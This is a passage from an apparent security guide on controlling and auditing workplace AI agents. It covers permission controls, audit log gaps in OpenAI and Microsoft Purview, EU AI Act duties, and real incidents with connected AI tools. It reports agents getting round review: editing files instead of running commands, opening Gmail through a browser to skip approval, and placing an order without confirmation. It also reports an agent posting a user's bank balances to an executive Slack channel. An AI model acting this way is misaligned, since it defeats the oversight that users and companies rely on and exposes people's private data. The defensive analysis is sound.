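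An action constraint can block some harmful actions before any review begins. If four of the ten harmful actions were emails to strangers, a correct rule on recipients would stop all four, leaving six for the reviewer to catch.

### Fixed rules, model judgement and asking the user

Researchers have proposed many combinations of these controls. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. It also covers five commercial agents, examined in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex.

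Three aims are common among the 21 systems reviewed. Twelve systems try to reduce the work of setting permissions, for example by accepting rules in plain language. Eleven express their rules in a formally defined way. Twelve enforce their rules deterministically, so that ordinary code or the user, rather than a model, decides whether an action complies. No system fully achieves all three aims.

A clerk can set a rule for the invoice agent most easily in plain language, but somebody or something then has to interpret it. If a model interprets it again for every action, its answers can vary. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 actions to Claude Code's reviewer three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. If a model instead converts the sentence into a fixed rule once, as OpenAI does with constraints, a person can check the rule before it takes effect. The rule may still be wrong,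 but it should be wrong in the same way each time, which makes the mistake easier to find.

Michael and Roesner found that the commercial agents mostly either asked the user constantly or let a model decide with little explanation or control. The Claude chatbot sometimes let the model decide without telling the user. With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking, and the researchers could prevent this only by blocking the tool. Anthropic now documents this behaviour as part of auto mode and offers Manual mode for people who want to approve these actions themselves.

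They also found a reason not to rely on any single control. ChatGPT asked for approval before using Gmail through its connector, but in agent mode, which operates a remote browser, it could open Gmail without asking. Ji and colleagues' agents similarly avoided review by editing files instead of running commands. Before trusting a constraint, a reviewer or an approval request, a company should check whether the agent can get the same result another way.

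The commercial agents did better than the research systems in one respect, which was letting users change or revoke permissions later. Only six of the 21 systems clearly allow this. Being unable to change permissions would be a serious problem for an agent like the clerk's, whose job has changed since May.

Michael and Roesner couldn't inspect the commercial products' code, and the products have changed since June. They also didn't examine workspace agents, so their survey doesn't show how well OpenAI's constraints work. Its main conclusion still seems right, because each kind of control has a weakness that better engineering won't entirely remove. A fixed rule can't cover a situation nobody expected, a model can misread what the user wanted, and people stop paying attention.

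### Which actions suit which control

Fixed limits suit actions the company can classify as acceptable or unacceptable in advance. Automated reviewers suit long jobs with many different steps, where no one could write a rule for each step and a mistake is easy to undo. Human review is best saved for a few decisions that depend on knowledge the software doesn't have.

| Action | Suitable control |
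|---|---|
| Emailing anyone except the auditor | A constraint that refuses it |
| Reading purchase orders | A service account that can open nothing else |
| Posting a mismatch to the accounts channel | A constraint on the channel, and no approval once the contractor has left |
| Sorting and renaming several hundred old invoices | An automated reviewer, with the permitted folder stated and backups available |
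| Emailing the monthly list to the auditor | A constraint on the address, then the clerk's approval |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | Approval from a second person, who phones the supplier |

The clerk can't use all of these on ChatGPT, where the choice for a workspace agent is between constraints and approval requests. An automated reviewer wouldn't help much with the email to the auditor anyway. Once a constraint has fixed the address, the most likely remaining mistake is in the attachment, which the clerk can check by opening it and comparing the totals with last month's.

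## What audit logs record and what they miss

Even with a fixed recipient and the clerk's approval, a bad email may still go out, and the company will then need three kinds of record to find out how it happened. Change records show who created, shared or published an agent, and who altered its connectors or sign-in settings. Run records show what started the agent each time and which tools it called. The connected system, such as Gmail, keeps its own log, which shows what happened to the data but usually not why.

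### Tracing one email

Suppose an email containing last quarter's invoices goes from the clerk's Gmail address to a stranger on Monday 30 November. The log entries below are invented. The first four use fields listed in Elastic's guide to importing OpenAI's logs. Elastic sells software for searching logs.

| Record | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| App connections | 26 May, 10:12 | The clerk connects Gmail (connection 41) |
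| Changes | 27 November, 16:40 | The clerk publishes version 12, with Gmail on connection 41 and approval set to "never" |
| Runs | 30 November, 08:00:02 | Run 907 starts on version 12; started by the weekday schedule |
| Runs | 30 November, 08:03:10 | Run 907 calls "send email" on connection 41; completed |
| Gmail's own log | 30 November, 08:03:11 | The clerk's account sends a message to an unknown address |

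An investigator can start with Gmail's entry and work backwards. The account and time match a connector call in run 907. The schedule started that run, so nobody asked for the email. Nobody approved it either, because the run used version 12, which the clerk had published three days earlier with approval turned off. Connection 41 leads back to the clerk's personal login.

Gmail's entry is the hardest to match to a run because it has no run number. If two agents used the clerk's login at about the same time, the investigator might not be able to tell which one sent the email. Elastic's listed fields for an agent's connector calls include the action, the connection and the result, but not the recipient or the text. OpenAI's separate log of app requests does include these details, but a company should check whether its agents' calls appear there.

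The entries also don't show why the agent sent the invoices. If the cause was hidden text in a PDF, the investigator would have to find that PDF among the invoices that arrived over the weekend, and someone might have deleted it. At least two people would then have helped cause the email: the stranger who wrote the hidden text and the clerk who turned off approval.

Even with approval turned on, the log might not name the approver. Elastic lists a field for whether an agent's call had to ask the user for something first, but no field for the user's answer. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it lists a field that shows whether someone approved or denied a call. A company that needs proof of who approved a payment should test whether the log names the approver before relying on it.

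### OpenAI's compliance logs

OpenAI logs these events for workspace agents:

- changes to an agent and to its triggers
- the start, completion or failure of each run
- messages the agent writes
- connector calls, and the sign-in each one uses
- use of skills (reusable instructions)
- reading, writing and deleting the agent's memory

OpenAI writes the events to files that each cover about ten minutes, and nobody can alter a file afterwards. It aims to include 99% of events in these files within 30 minutes. If a company's agents produce 2,000 events a day, about 20 could take longer even if OpenAI meets this target, so a missing entry isn't immediately suspicious. The delay also means that an alert about an agent's email, if it's based on these logs, will usually arrive after the agent has sent it.

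The same event can appear more than once because OpenAI would rather deliver a duplicate than lose an entry. Each event has its own number, which the company's software should use to remove duplicates so that one email to the auditor doesn't look like two.

OpenAI keeps these logs for at most 30 days, according to Elastic. In the invented example, the investigator can see the May entry only because the company had been saving its own copies. An Enterprise customer should start collecting the logs when it turns agents on, because it can't recover older ones later.

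### Microsoft's Purview records

Purview is Microsoft's product for auditing and protecting company data. For Copilot Studio, Microsoft lists audit events for creating, deleting, renaming, sharing and publishing an agent, and for changing its sign-in settings, components and detailed logging.

When someone uses an agent, Purview records a CopilotInteraction event. According to Microsoft, the event can identify the user, the agent, the agent's version, and the files and emails the agent opened. If the invoices arrived in Outlook and the agent ran in Copilot Studio, the investigator might be able to use this list to find the harmful PDF. But the list hasn't always been complete. *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders*, from Office 365 for IT Pros, reports that Microsoft had to fix Copilot audit records that lacked some file details.

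The audit event doesn't contain the text of the conversation. Microsoft stores that separately, and another Purview tool tries to retrieve it. Copilot Studio can record these events only for users with a Microsoft 365 licence, and Microsoft excludes some channels from logging. Microsoft describes the events as records of user interactions, so a company should check what Purview records when an agent runs on a schedule without a user.

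The default retention periods vary considerably:

| Record | Kept for |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's compliance logs | Up to 30 days |
| Use of Microsoft's copilots and Copilot Studio agents | 180 days |
| Activity in Exchange (email), SharePoint and Entra | 180 days, or one year with an E5 licence |
| Use of other companies' AI apps, as logged in Purview | 180 days |

The second and third rows come from *Control 3.1*, a guide to Copilot logging. A customer with Microsoft's premium audit product can set longer retention periods, as Ilango (2025), a Microsoft employee, explains in *How long the copilot interactions are stored without a retention policy*. Without such a change, an E5 customer investigating a leak after eight months might still see that the clerk's account opened a SharePoint file, but not that an agent was using the account.

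### Which agents Purview covers

In May 2026, Microsoft listed eight kinds of agent that Purview supports, including Copilot Studio, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Foundry agents, and any agent registered in Entra. Coverage seems best for agents with their own identity in Agent 365. Microsoft turns on auditing for these agents automatically and covers their exchanges with people, tools and other agents.

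Purview does less for other companies' products. Microsoft's *Map Purview capabilities to agent types* rates its coverage of ChatGPT Enterprise agents as limited. Purview supports auditing and a risk overview for agents in Anthropic's Claude Enterprise, but not data protection. Logging employees' use of non-Microsoft AI apps also requires pay-as-you-go billing, which is off by default. OpenAI's own logs are therefore the main source of audit records for the invoice agent.

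Purview's records of administrators' actions also have gaps. Microsoft (2025) announced that Purview would log when an administrator blocks, deploys or deletes an agent. In early 2026, Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* reported a test in which these entries appeared only for Copilot Studio agents. Blocking a SharePoint agent or one of Microsoft's prebuilt agents left no entry. Microsoft may have extended the logging since then.

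### When documented events don't appear

Microsoft's list of events shows what Purview should record. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes what happened when researchers checked. In August 2025, they created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it, then waited 24 hours for the entries to appear. Four documented types of event were missing:

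- changes to an agent's sign-in settings
- changes to its detailed logging
- sharing it with other users
- publishing it

Datadog reported the problem on 2 September. Microsoft reproduced it, rated it "Important" and fixed it by 5 October, and Datadog confirmed that all four events were appearing. In November, Datadog repeated the test and found that the first two were missing again. Microsoft said in December that another fix was coming, but in January one of the two events appeared only some of the time and the other not at all. On 2 March 2026, Microsoft replied that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. Datadog published its findings eight days later and said the two events were still unreliable.

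Microsoft reproduced the original fault, so it is well established. The later one is less certain, because Datadog sells log monitoring, gives no failure rate and may have tested under unusual conditions. But intermittent faults are hard to reproduce, so Microsoft's reply doesn't show that the logs are complete.

The two unreliable events matter more than most because, when they are missing, someone with editing rights can open an agent to people who haven't signed in, or turn off its detailed logging, without leaving a record. For the affected weeks in 2025, a company can't treat an empty log as evidence that nobody changed an agent. It can still check who signed in to Copilot Studio and who created or deleted agents, but this only identifies people to ask about possible changes.

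### When the log names the wrong person

In the invented example, Gmail's log lists the clerk as the sender of the invoices at 8:03, though the clerk may have been on a train at the time. An employer who looked only at that log could accuse the wrong person. Conversely, an employee who leaked the invoices by hand could blame the agent. A missing record of an agent run would count against that excuse only if the company could show that its logs were complete.

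How serious the problem is depends on the connected account:

| Connected account | Whom Gmail's log names | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| End user's | The person running the agent | Whether that person or the agent wrote the email |
| Builder's (the clerk's) | The clerk, whoever ran the agent | Who ran it, and whether the clerk sent the email by hand |
| Service account for one agent | The agent's account | Who ran it |

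The run record should show who ran the agent, but according to Elastic's field list, it includes the user's account number only "when available". Someone who calls the agent from Slack might appear under just a display name, which would be poor evidence of identity if the person were an outside contractor or shared a name with a colleague.

Change records can also mislead, because a ChatGPT agent's editors share one draft and the person who publishes a version may not have written a harmful instruction in it. An investigator should compare the saved versions as well as check who published the last one.

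Purview also doesn't create a CopilotInteraction event when someone uses an agent without signing in. The builder can send conversations to Application Insights, Microsoft's monitoring service for developers, but an editor can turn that off, and Datadog found that the log omitted this change, among others. The simplest remedy is to require a sign-in for any agent that can open company data.

### Which events deserve an alert

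An agent that runs every day produces thousands of routine entries, and a security team that gets an alert for each will soon ignore them. These few are worth someone's attention:

| Event | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| An agent stops requiring a sign-in | Strangers may be able to use it, and Purview won't record what they do |
| Someone changes an agent's detailed logging | Later evidence may be missing |
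| An agent that can write goes live with approval set to "never" | Nobody will see its actions beforehand |
| An agent gains a connector or a shared connection | Data has a new way out |
| Someone shares or publishes unusually many agents | It may be a mistake or a stolen account |
| An agent's account emails a new domain | The agent may be sending data to a stranger |
| No log files arrive for an hour | The company may have stopped collecting evidence |

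Datadog recommends alerts for the first two and suggests watching for high volumes of sharing and publishing.

The third alert, for agents with approval set to "never", should also check whether the agent can write. Otherwise it would flag many harmless agents, such as the sales agent in a sample entry in Elastic's guide, which has approval set to "never" but can only read from its connector.

### Testing the logs

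A company can repeat Datadog's test by creating a test agent with no access to real data, making each change that should trigger an alert, writing down the times, and searching for the log entries a day later. This also reveals mistakes in the company's own searches. For example, Microsoft lists one event as "BotAppInsightsUpdate", while Datadog searches for "BotUpdateOperation-BotAppInsightsUpdate". A search for the wrong name would find nothing even if the logging worked.

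One successful test doesn't rule out an intermittent fault. If a fraction $q$ of events never reach the log, and the failures are independent, the chance that $n$ tests reveal the fault is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If half the events are missing from the log, five test changes have a 97% chance of revealing the fault. If one in ten is missing, 29 are needed for a 95% chance. Making that many by hand is impractical, but a script could make them every night and report any that don't appear in the log.

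The company can also compare the logs with each other. If the invoice agent had a service account that nothing else used, every email from that account should match a run, and every completed "send email" call should match an email. Any mismatch would point to a missing entry or to someone else using the account. The comparison is much less useful when the agent uses the clerk's own login, because the clerk also sends email by hand.

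Audit log searches can be slow, so they are worth practising before an incident. When Topedia searched 90 days of Purview records, one search took 3 hours and 20 minutes and another took 7 minutes.

### The privacy cost

Detailed logs help investigators because they contain what people typed, but that can include things employees wouldn't want a manager to read. Someone might ask an agent how to report harassment, or paste in a doctor's letter to get help with a sick-leave form. Elastic's field list for workspace agents includes the message that started a run. Its guide's sample entries for sign-ins and app requests also include the user's city and approximate coordinates.

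After an employee deletes a chat, they no longer see it, but their company can still retrieve it through OpenAI's Compliance API for up to 30 days, according to Cyberhaven's *ChatGPT Enterprise Deployment Documentation*.

Both vendors let companies limit who reads conversation text and how long it is kept. According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, only a workspace owner can grant access to conversation messages, while administrators can grant access to some other logs, such as sign-in logs. In Microsoft Purview, a company can set the retention of conversation text to zero days and still keep the audit events. Microsoft announced in *Separate Retention policies for Copilots and AI Apps* (2026) that companies could set different retention periods for Copilot and for other AI apps. Microsoft's insider-risk tool replaces users' names with pseudonyms by default.

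Companies should keep some text from agents that can write to company systems, because without it investigators might never learn what someone asked the agent to do. A reasonable compromise is to keep event records for a year and text for a month or two, and to let only a few people open the text, for a stated reason. The company should tell employees about this in advance. It can also check who reads the logs, since OpenAI's audit log records requests to list log files.

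### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for logs and human oversight, but the ones described here apply only to "high-risk" systems. The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a "deployer". The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what deployers of high-risk systems must do:

- Follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works.
- Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
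- Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as they control them, unless other law provides otherwise.
- Tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.
- Suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

Neither vendor's default retention period would meet the six-month rule. OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days and Microsoft for 180, but six calendar months last 181 to 184 days, so even a deployer relying on Microsoft's default would delete its logs one to four days too early. An approval button might not satisfy the oversight rule either, given how many dangerous requests people approved in the 2026 tests.

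These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system in use before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, though public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

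Most office agents fall outside the high-risk category because of their purpose. Annex III covers certain uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Matching invoices with purchase orders isn't covered, even if the agent can open a lot of confidential data. Data protection law still applies to that data and to the logs.

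Employment is the area an ordinary company is most likely to enter by accident. An agent that a personnel manager built to rank job applicants would probably be high-risk. According to *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026), this can be true even if a person makes the final decision, as long as the tool materially influences it.

The company might then have more duties than an ordinary deployer. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk may take on the provider's obligations. A personnel manager could make that change by typing a description into an agent builder.

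The draft guidelines could also affect the platform's vendor, because agent-builder platforms are sold for a very wide range of work. Under the draft, a product presented as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes them. But the Commission published the draft for consultation, the guidelines won't be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

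For now, a company in the EU should add each agent's purpose to its inventory and have someone check any agent that helps to hire, assess or manage people. It should do this before the agent goes live, because a log kept for six months is little help to an applicant whom the agent wrongly rejected.

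## Incidents with connected AI tools and the controls that bear on them

The invoice agent's email to a stranger is a made-up example, but several real companies have exposed data through connected AI tools. In 2025, intruders stole access tokens from the sales-software company Salesloft and used them to get into its customers' data. In 2026, an intruder used a stolen token to break into the web-hosting company Vercel. In October 2026, an agent posted its user's bank balances in a company Slack channel with no attacker involved. That month, a security startup also entered Anthropic's business systems through other companies' software. None of these cases involved an agent built by an employee in ChatGPT or Copilot Studio, but the invoice agent depends on the same kinds of connection.

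### Stolen tokens at Salesloft

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent for sales. Many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and some had also connected it to their email in Google Workspace. Drift held an access token for each connection. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that an intruder used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from Salesforce customers between 8 and 18 August 2025, and possibly for longer. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

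The intruder also took refresh tokens, longer-lived credentials used to get new access tokens, so customers weren't safe until somebody revoked the connections. Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and revoked all of Drift's connections to Salesforce the next day, according to the security company Field Effect. The revocation came 12 days after the first known theft.

At first, the problem seemed limited to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection. According to the security company Wiz, the intruder used them to access a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August. For the 19 days in between, a company that used Drift only for email could have believed that the incident didn't affect it. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that Google then advised customers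 to treat any token for Drift's integrations as compromised.

An approval request could not have stopped these thefts, because the intruder sent requests directly to Salesforce and there was no agent run to pause. An action constraint or an automated reviewer in Drift would not have stopped them, for the same reason.

### What a thief can do with an agent's token

The reach formula shows which limits still work after a theft. In $R = (A \cap B \cap S) \times O$, the agent-builder platform enforces $A$ and $B$, the actions that the administrator and the builder allow. A thief who uses the token outside the platform avoids both, which leaves only the scope $S$ and the objects the account can open, $O$:

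$$R_{\text{stolen}} = S \times O$$

The scope of the invoice agent's Google Drive connection from the earlier example covers reading, editing and sharing, but the clerk has restricted the agent to reading. As before, the table counts pairs of one action and one file.

| Connected account and scope | The agent's normal reach | A thief's reach with the token |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's login; read, edit and share | 14,000 | 42,000 |
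| Clerk's login; read only | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Service account for one folder; read, edit and share | 1,200 | 3,600 |
| Service account for one folder; read only | 1,200 | 1,200 |

The clerk's restriction makes the agent safer in daily use, but someone who steals its token could still edit and share files as well as read them. A token with a narrower scope helps in both cases, and an account with less access helps more. Since the clerk can't pick individual scopes on Google's sign-in page, a company that wants a read-only token has to choose a product that requests one or ask the vendor to offer it.

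For Drift's customers, an inventory would have been most useful after the theft. Google advised them to review every outside product connected to Drift, replace the credentials, and check each connected system for signs of intrusion. A company that already had a list of those connections could start within minutes. Without it, the company might have disconnected Salesforce but overlooked a mailbox that a sales manager had connected two years earlier. The inventory has to cover purchased tools as well as agents that employees have built, because companies buy Drift ready-made.

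### An employee's sign-up at Vercel

The Vercel incident began with a tool one employee had chosen. Vercel said the incident "originated with a compromise of Context.ai, a third-party AI tool" (Paganini, 2026, *Third-party AI hack triggers Vercel breach, internal environments accessed*). The attacker used that compromise to take over the employee's Google Workspace account and then reached parts of Vercel's internal systems.

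Field Effect reports that, by Context.ai's account, the company detected and contained an intrusion into its cloud systems in March 2026. The intrusion affected its AI Office Suite, a consumer product it has since withdrawn. After Vercel shared information with it, Context.ai concluded that the intruder had probably taken some users' tokens and used one to access a Vercel employee's account. The employee had signed up for the product independently. VPN Central's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets* adds that the employee had granted the app broad permissions in Google Workspace.

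Inside Vercel, the attacker read some customers' environment variables, which are settings a program loads when it runs and can include keys to other services, such as payment systems. Vercel described the variables as non-sensitive, but VPN Central called some of them secrets in its headline. By 24 April, Vercel had found a few more affected accounts, along with a separate group of customer accounts whose compromise apparently hadn't started on its systems. So not every compromised account in the news that month traces back to Context.ai.

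It is unclear who noticed the leak first. A timeline from the security company Trend Micro includes one customer's report that OpenAI had warned of a leaked API key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel published its bulletin. Trend Micro marks this as coming from a single source. Even if it is right, Vercel may already have been investigating.

Vercel had a better chance of preventing its incident than Drift's customers had of preventing theirs. If Vercel employees had needed an administrator's approval to connect outside apps to Google Workspace, an administrator would have had to review Context.ai before it received a token. Microsoft's IT department has a similar rule for its own staff. The administrator might still have approved the app, but perhaps with narrower permissions.

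An inventory might also have helped, because Google keeps a list of the apps employees have connected. Somebody would have had to check the list and remove the app before the attacker used the token. Trend Micro dates that use to March, the same month as Context.ai's intrusion, so a yearly review would probably have come too late.

Vercel also couldn't rely on the vendor, Context.ai, to warn it. Context.ai believed it had contained the intrusion and only later realized that tokens were missing. Even a prompt warning to users of a consumer product might have reached the employee but not the security team.

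Narrower scopes would have limited what the attacker could do with the token. But once the attacker had taken over the employee's account, they could do whatever the employee could, whatever the token's scope. It is uncertain which permission made the takeover possible, so a narrower scope may or may not have prevented it.

### A bank statement in the executives' Slack channel

At the start of October 2026, an AI agent posted the personal bank balances of Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, in his company's executive Slack channel under Mac's name. Mac was using Grok Bot, a product from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI that lets people give jobs to agents called Bots. *Man Says He Was Mortified* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the post as a "monthly financial audit" that itemised Mac's spending, including septic tank drains for a home gym in a barn. When Mac complained, the bot replied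 that it would check the channel and delete the post if it was still there, which could not help with any colleagues who had already read it.

To do this, the agent needed access to read Mac's finances and to post to Slack as him. SpaceXAI had announced a connection to bank, card and investment accounts on 26 September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot's Finance Integration Puts AI Inside Your Bank and Brokerage* (2026), but it isn't clear that Mac used it. Each kind of access has an obvious purpose by itself, but together they allowed the agent to share information from a bank account with a group of executives on Slack.

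Reports give two explanations for the mistake. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, attributes it to agents sharing one cloud computer. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026) says the agent confused the names of chats. These could both be true, since shared access would explain how the agent could post in that channel, and the confusion over names why it picked it.

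Cursor's documentation page *Work with Grok Bot* supports the first half of this. It explains that all of a user's Bots work on the same computer, share its files and sign-ins, and can use every connected app. Each Bot has its own screen, but the screens are "not security boundaries". If a user creates one Bot for expenses and another for office messages, both have the same access to Slack, though the user might reasonably think the expenses Bot can't post there. Deleting a Bot may not fix this, because its files and sign-ins can stay on the shared computer.

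Of the four incidents, this is the only one in which an approval request would have had a good chance of preventing the harm. Cursor advises users to require approval for sending and publishing. Mac could have seen the problem from just the channel's name and the first line of the post, without knowing the earlier steps. Approving a report once a month would also cause little approval fatigue. But the request would have had to show those details, and even then it might have failed, as Hossain and colleagues' experiment showed.

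Approval rules that cover only external sharing leave a gap, because exposing personal or payroll data to the wrong colleagues can be as bad as exposing it to strangers. Cursor suggests telling a Bot never to send "external messages" without approval, but that rule might not have covered the post in Mac's executive channel, which was internal. The confirmation step that Google plans for sharing data outside a company would have the same gap.

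Agents also must not be able to skip the approval step. InternetUA describes a shopper who asked an agent to find a replacement for a returned swimsuit. The agent placed an order and paid with the refund, bypassing the usual confirmation.

Fixed limits would have been more dependable. Restricting the agent to posting in a private channel would have stopped this message, whatever caused the confusion. Better still, Mac could have kept the bank account out of any tool that could post to the company's Slack. His company could have tried to enforce this with Cursor's team policy, which can block an app for everyone. But Cursor warns that blocking an app doesn't block the service's website, where a Bot can sign in through its browser. Blocking the website too requires network controls that Cursor offers only to Enterprise customers.

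An audit log would only have recorded the post, and Slack's own record would presumably name Mac as the author.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

In the fourth case, the AI agents belonged to the intruder. Cathedral, a security startup whose founders had worked at DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, told Anthropic in October 2026 that its agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the agents used flaws in business software Anthropic had bought from other companies. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), relaying a Washington Post report, describes the software as programs for administration and sales. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

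Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it was limited to some information in its IT, sales and personnel systems. The intrusion did not expose its source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic says that its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it blocked the access the same day. It has no evidence that anyone else used the flaws.

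The two companies disagree about how serious the incident was and whether Cathedral behaved properly. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security. It also says Cathedral broke the rules of its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, while Cathedral maintains that it followed research standards (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Both have an interest in how the finding is seen, since Cathedral is a security startup that benefits if it seems dramatic, and Anthropic benefits if it seems mild. They agree that outsiders read confidential business data through third-party software.

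Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, told the Post that connecting outside apps to company systems is already a huge problem for everyone. The invoice agent is a small example, since a flaw in Gmail, Drive, Slack or ChatGPT could expose the invoices even if the clerk wrote careful instructions.

An inventory can show which programs hold salary data or can open Slack, so the company knows what to disconnect when a flaw turns up, but it can't reveal an unknown flaw in someone else's program. Narrower access might have reduced what Cathedral found, but nobody outside the two companies can say by how much, because it is unclear what permissions the software had.

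Monitoring did more at Anthropic than it could have done for Mac. A security team has time to react to an intruder who explores a company's systems for hours, even if the log entries arrive half an hour late, but a Slack post does its damage in seconds. The Drift thefts went on for at least ten days, so an alert on unusually large exports from Salesforce might have let a customer stop them sooner.

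### Which controls would have helped

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 also involved an AI tool, but it is hard to match with a control. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers used one of the company's internal AI tools along with a tampered developer tool. The AI tool helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on Binance's wallets, according to *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026). Binance's account is preliminary. Because the AI tool's exact permissions aren't public, it is impossible to tell whether narrower access would have stopped the attackers or only made them take another route. The table below therefore leaves Binance out.

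The other four incidents aren't a fair sample of what goes wrong. They became public because a company issued a statement, a startup wanted attention or the victim posted about it. An agent that shows one colleague another's salary would rarely make the news, so mistakes like Mac's may be far more common than one case in four. A company therefore can't use the table to decide how to divide its security budget. The table shows what each control could have done in these cases, judging from the published accounts.

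| Control | Salesloft Drift | Vercel | Mac's bank details | Anthropic and Cathedral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of connected tools | Limited the damage, by speeding up revocation | Prevented it, if someone had removed the app in time | Little use, since Mac knew about the agent | Limited the damage, by showing what to disconnect |
| Administrator's approval of new connections | Little use if the company wanted Drift | Prevented it, if the administrator had refused | Prevented it, if the policy also covered websites | Little use against an unknown flaw |
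| Narrower scopes or accounts | Limited what the tokens could open | Limited the token's use, and perhaps prevented the takeover | Prevented it, if the agent had no access to Slack | Probably limited what Cathedral could read |
| Approval gate | No effect, because stolen tokens bypass it | No effect, because stolen tokens bypass it | Probably prevented it, if the request showed the channel and text | No effect, because the intruder controlled the agents |
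| Action constraint | No effect | No effect | Prevented it, by allowing only a private channel | No effect |
| Logs and alerts | Limited the damage, if an alert had caught the exports | Limited the damage, if an alert had caught the unusual access | Only recorded it | Limited the damage, since Anthropic blocked access the same day |
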